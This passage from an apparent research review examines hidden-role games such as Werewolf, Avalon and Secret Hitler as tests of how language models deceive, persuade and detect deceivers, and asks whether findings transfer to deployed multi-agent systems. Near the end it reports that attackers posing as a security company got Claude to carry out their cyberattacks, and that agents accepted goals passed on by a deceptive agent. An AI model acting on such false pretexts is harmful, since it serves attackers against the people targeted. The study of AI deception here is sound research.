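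Altera's researchers compared whole groups of agents, some with influencers who favoured the tax and some with influencers who opposed it. This comparison can show that a campaign had an effect, but not which message changed an agent's mind. To measure persuasion in a world without fixed phases, the researchers also had to add set times for paying tax and a vote on the rule.

### A disinformation game with human players

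In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead made Werewolf more like an online forum. They recruited 25 people in Singapore and divided them into five groups, each with a Disinformer (the wolf), a Moderator (loosely modelled on the seer) and three ordinary Users. Everyone knew who the Moderator was, but the other roles stayed secret until the end.

The groups discussed contentious topics, such as whether women should do national service. The Disinformer had to push the group towards an assigned opinion and post at least one false item per round. All players could use a chatbot, an uncensored version of the open-weight model Mixtral. After each discussion, the players debated who the Disinformer was and voted. Each group played four rounds with the same roles, and each member of the winning side received about two US dollars per round.

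The Disinformer received the most votes in five of the 20 rounds and tied for the most in one other. A random choice among the four players with secret roles would also be right about five times in 20. This is weak evidence about how well people in general can find a disinformer, because only five groups played, but the games do show how these players went wrong.

In the first group, an innocent User drew suspicion for holding a minority opinion and received the most votes three times in a row. The group found the Disinformer only in the last round, after noticing how many posts looked machine-written. In another group, the Disinformer avoided attention while the others suspected a User who wrote emotionally. In the final round, this Disinformer claimed that education was not correlated with earnings. The suspected User said this was false, but the others ignored the objection and voted for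 that User again.

Some of these results may well apply to real forums, where an unpopular opinion or an angry tone can also attract suspicion. The study also shows a little about the effects of lasting relationships, because roles stayed the same for four rounds. Early suspicion of the innocent User carried over from one round to the next, which couldn't happen if the roles were redrawn each round.

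Other results come from the game's rules. In the third group, one User proposed voting for a different person each round, which would guarantee everyone on the good side at least one bonus. Over the four rounds, the group's votes fell once on each of the four possible suspects. In the fourth group, a User kept claiming to be the Disinformer, and the real one went undetected in all four rounds. Such tricks make sense when the aim is to win a guessing game. Lim and colleagues list the difference in aim as a limitation, since people on social media mostly want to exchange opinions, not work out who is who.

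The vote also measures only whether the group found the Disinformer. A real disinformer may care more about changing opinions, and could do so even after everyone has become suspicious. Lim and colleagues asked the players for their opinions on the topic throughout the game, a measure closer to the outcome that matters on a forum.

### Do models play as people do?

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that games among language models produce stiff, formulaic talk. They give two examples. In one, a model says it is sad that a player died and that the group must quickly find the seer and the witch, which adds nothing to the discussion. In the other, from Foaster's games, a witch saved a villager during the night but then believed a wolf who claimed to have been the one attacked. The examples are telling, but the study doesn't measure how common such talk is.

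Song and colleagues collected more than 80 games, with 48 players and 15 sets of rules, from *Panda Kill*, a Chinese television programme in which skilled people play Werewolf. In one speech, a wolf posing as the guard dares the other wolves to reveal themselves and attack player 11. The village hears an innocent player's taunt, but the speech is also an instruction to the other wolves, because a wolf who reveals itself ends the day's discussion early and player 11 is one of the last two special roles. An experimenter who measured only how the speech changed the villagers' beliefs would miss this instruction, which was its main purpose.

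The researchers turned such moments into multiple-choice questions. A model receives the public information that the winning side's most valuable player had at that moment and chooses among nine options. The correct answer paraphrases what that person did. The questions cover five skills, including detecting deception and weighing what would have happened after a different choice. In a second test, the model votes, and the researchers compare its vote with that person's.

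| Model | Speech questions (average) | Votes matching the human player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 50% on the speech questions. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as close to random, but random guessing among nine options would score only about 11%. All the models therefore recognise human strategies to some extent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because the researchers used that model to write the questions and the wrong options.

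It is also unclear what score to expect from a model that plays like a person, because Song and colleagues give no human score for comparison. A winning player's choice may have been one of several good ones, and another skilled player might often have chosen differently. And picking a good move from a list is easier than thinking of one during a game, so a high score wouldn't show that the model's own speeches resemble human ones.

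Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, compares models with people more directly, using Secret Hitler, a game in which a hidden fascist minority tries to pass its policies or get its leader elected. Games among the models were about 40% shorter than human ones, and models playing fascists tended to give themselves away. Bauer also placed models in situations from the end of games between expert human players. Llama 3.1 70B's votes matched the experts' 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for simple rule-based bots.

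The bots agreed with human votes at a high rate even though they ignore what anyone has said. A liberal bot always votes yes, and a fascist bot votes yes only if a fascist is in the proposed government. A high score on this measure therefore evidently doesn't require human-like reasoning about other players. The comparison also covers only cases in which the model had nominated someone with the same role as the expert's choice. The results show that Llama played differently from experts, but not how much of the difference lies in persuasion or deception.

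### How wolves talk

Cui and colleagues examined the language of models in much more detail, analysing 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. A seer talks about inspections and a hunter about shooting, so comparing all wolves with all good players would mix the effect of being a wolf with the effect of having a special role. The main comparison therefore covers only ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) and ordinary villagers (1,791 statements).

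Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty (0.074 more dictionary matches per 100 words) and slightly more expressing uncertainty (0.072 more), after adjustment for the model and the length of the statement. They also seemed to use more emotional language, but the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 when the Chinese word *tai* ("too") was excluded. A wolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" is using the word to make an argument, not to show emotion.

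Three people then rated 392 of the statements on scales from 0 to 3 without knowing who had made them. They gave wolves higher scores for excessive defensive explanation (by 0.42 points), for presenting themselves as fair or reliable (0.32), for talking about themselves (0.26) and for emotional emphasis (0.19). These differences are larger and easier to interpret than those in the word counts.

These results don't show how lying changes what players say, because Cui and colleagues did not check whether individual statements were true, and wolves differ from villagers in what they know and want even when they are telling the truth. A simple text classifier separated wolves from villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but it separated the good side's special roles from villagers, who are on the same side, with 89.8% accuracy. The classifier was therefore picking up what different roles talk about, and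 a lie detector could easily learn this instead of signs of lying. Both scores are probably inflated, because statements from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data.

The study has no human players, so it can't show whether people who play wolves talk the same way. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may be typical of strategic play in general rather than specific to language models.

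### Direct tests of transfer

The best evidence on whether a finding carries over would come from testing the same models, or the same trained skill, both in a game and elsewhere. Such tests are rare, and most use only games. Luo and colleagues point out that doing well in one game is different from transferring a skill to another.

The model trained by He and colleagues also won more often at three social games it hadn't trained on. The training did transfer, but the new games still had rules and winners, and the gain was much smaller than on the games the model had practised. People who judged Zhang and colleagues' trained agents found their play more persuasive and strategically competent than before. The improvement is therefore visible to people as well as to other models, but the judges were still assessing behaviour in the game.

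In *AVCORP* (November 2026), Saad, Zhang and colleagues tested whether what a model learns from artificial players transfers to human players. They generated 250 games of simplified Avalon, without Merlin or the Assassin. A program fixed the result of every quest in advance, and language models wrote the dialogue. For each statement, the model received a tactic to use, such as sharing evidence or turning an accusation around. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the two evil players.

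Their best detector identified exactly the right pair in 18 of 25 artificial games it hadn't seen, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol got 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14, but differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers then tested the detector on the 20 human games that Stepputtis and colleagues had collected.

| Detector | Right pair, artificial games | Right pair, human games | Average F1 over rounds, human games |
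|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first prompt | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, second prompt | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Best trained detector, second prompt | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

All the trained detectors had higher F1 scores (last column) than the untrained model on the human games, so some of what they learned carried over. But the best detector named the right pair in only seven of the 20 human games, while the untrained model with the first prompt did so in eight. F1 improved mainly because the detectors found more of the evil players, not because they made fewer false accusations.

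The extra roles and the sixth player in the human games may explain part of the drop. The training dialogue is another likely reason. From the second round on, GPT-5.2 chose each evil player's tactic from a fixed list and wrote most of the lines, so a detector can learn to recognise how GPT-5.2 writes an evasive answer without learning how people evade.

Saad and colleagues say that they have not tested their detector on deception outside Avalon. They add that doing so would require a new kind of task, because tests of deception in fields such as health care have no hidden roles for the detector to identify. This is a practical reason for the lack of evidence on whether skill at sorting players into two teams carries over to other settings.

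The wolves in Cui and colleagues' Chinese games and the deceiver in the Italian interrogations both hedged more than the players they were compared with. This small similarity is less likely to be a coincidence because the models, languages and tasks all differed. But in both cases a prompt assigned the deceptive role, so the similarity may reflect how models act out such a role.

### Are deployed agents more like players than like people?

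Many systems built from language models don't work like human conversation, which is what critics compare the games with. In a typical program for writing software, a planning agent writes a plan, a coding agent carries it out and a reviewing agent comments on the result. The program decides who acts next, and no agent can interrupt another. Anyone studying how such agents influence each other may therefore learn more from a game with fixed turns than from a human discussion.

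Findings about timing may carry over to open-ended settings. Huang and Xiao found that players copied earlier speakers under turn-taking, and that broadcast prevented this. Agents that review the same piece of code one after another might likewise copy the first verdict. If so, the program could have them all write their reviews before seeing anyone else's. The games give a reason to test this but not to assume it, because the reviewers share an aim and can inspect the code.

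The reply is weaker on the question of who hears what. In Werewolf, everyone hears every public statement. Chen and colleagues describe a wider range of structures in systems of language-model agents, including direct messages between two agents, hierarchies, and networks in which each agent is connected to only some of the others. In a hierarchy, a false statement may pass through a single coordinating agent, and there may be no other agent who can contradict it. Some systems also let agents respond to events as they happen, which is closer to the asynchronous Mafia games than to turn-taking.

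Findings about goals and suspicion are the least likely to hold in open-ended settings. In most working systems, the agents are supposed to cooperate. They aren't told that one of them is a traitor, and they have no regular vote to remove one. Much of what makes Werewolf players suspicious is therefore missing, so a model that is good at finding wolves may still accept a harmful instruction from another agent.

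A Werewolf score would be a poor guide to how well a model resists deception in open-ended settings, because Werewolf players know from the rules to expect a liar. Saad and colleagues mention two incidents in which the models had no such warning. In one, attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests, and Claude then carried out their cyberattacks. This resembles a false claim to be the seer, because the model couldn't easily check it. In the other, agents working towards a shared aim failed to distrust goals that a deceptive agent had passed on to them. This resembles the finding that models believe accusations from players they trust.

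### How old are the tested models?

Even a finding that holds in other settings may not hold for newer models. Most of the evidence about persuasion and deception comes from models much older or much smaller than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Luo and colleagues use to illustrate the current state of the field. Researchers now test these two models in unfamiliar games without instructions.

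| Study | Main models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | A version of Mixtral 8x7B (as the players' chatbot) | Early 2024 |
| Bauer | Llama 3.1 70B and others | July 2024 |
| Candussio and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and 13 others | Mostly 2025 |
| Huang and Xiao | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 |
| Saad and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 2025 and 2026 |

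Findings that models are bad at something go out of date fastest. Bauer concludes that current models are still ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns. That may be true of Llama 3.1, but it is no longer true of the best models, as GPT-6 Astra showed by posing as an investigator in Blood on the Clocktower.

Findings about the cues that give liars away may soon be out of date. A model that lies better than Haiku 4.5 would still claim to be a citizen when assigned the mafia role, and it could just as easily avoid hedging or overlong explanations. Effects that come from the rules should change more slowly. Even a more capable model can't answer an accusation made after it has used its only turn.
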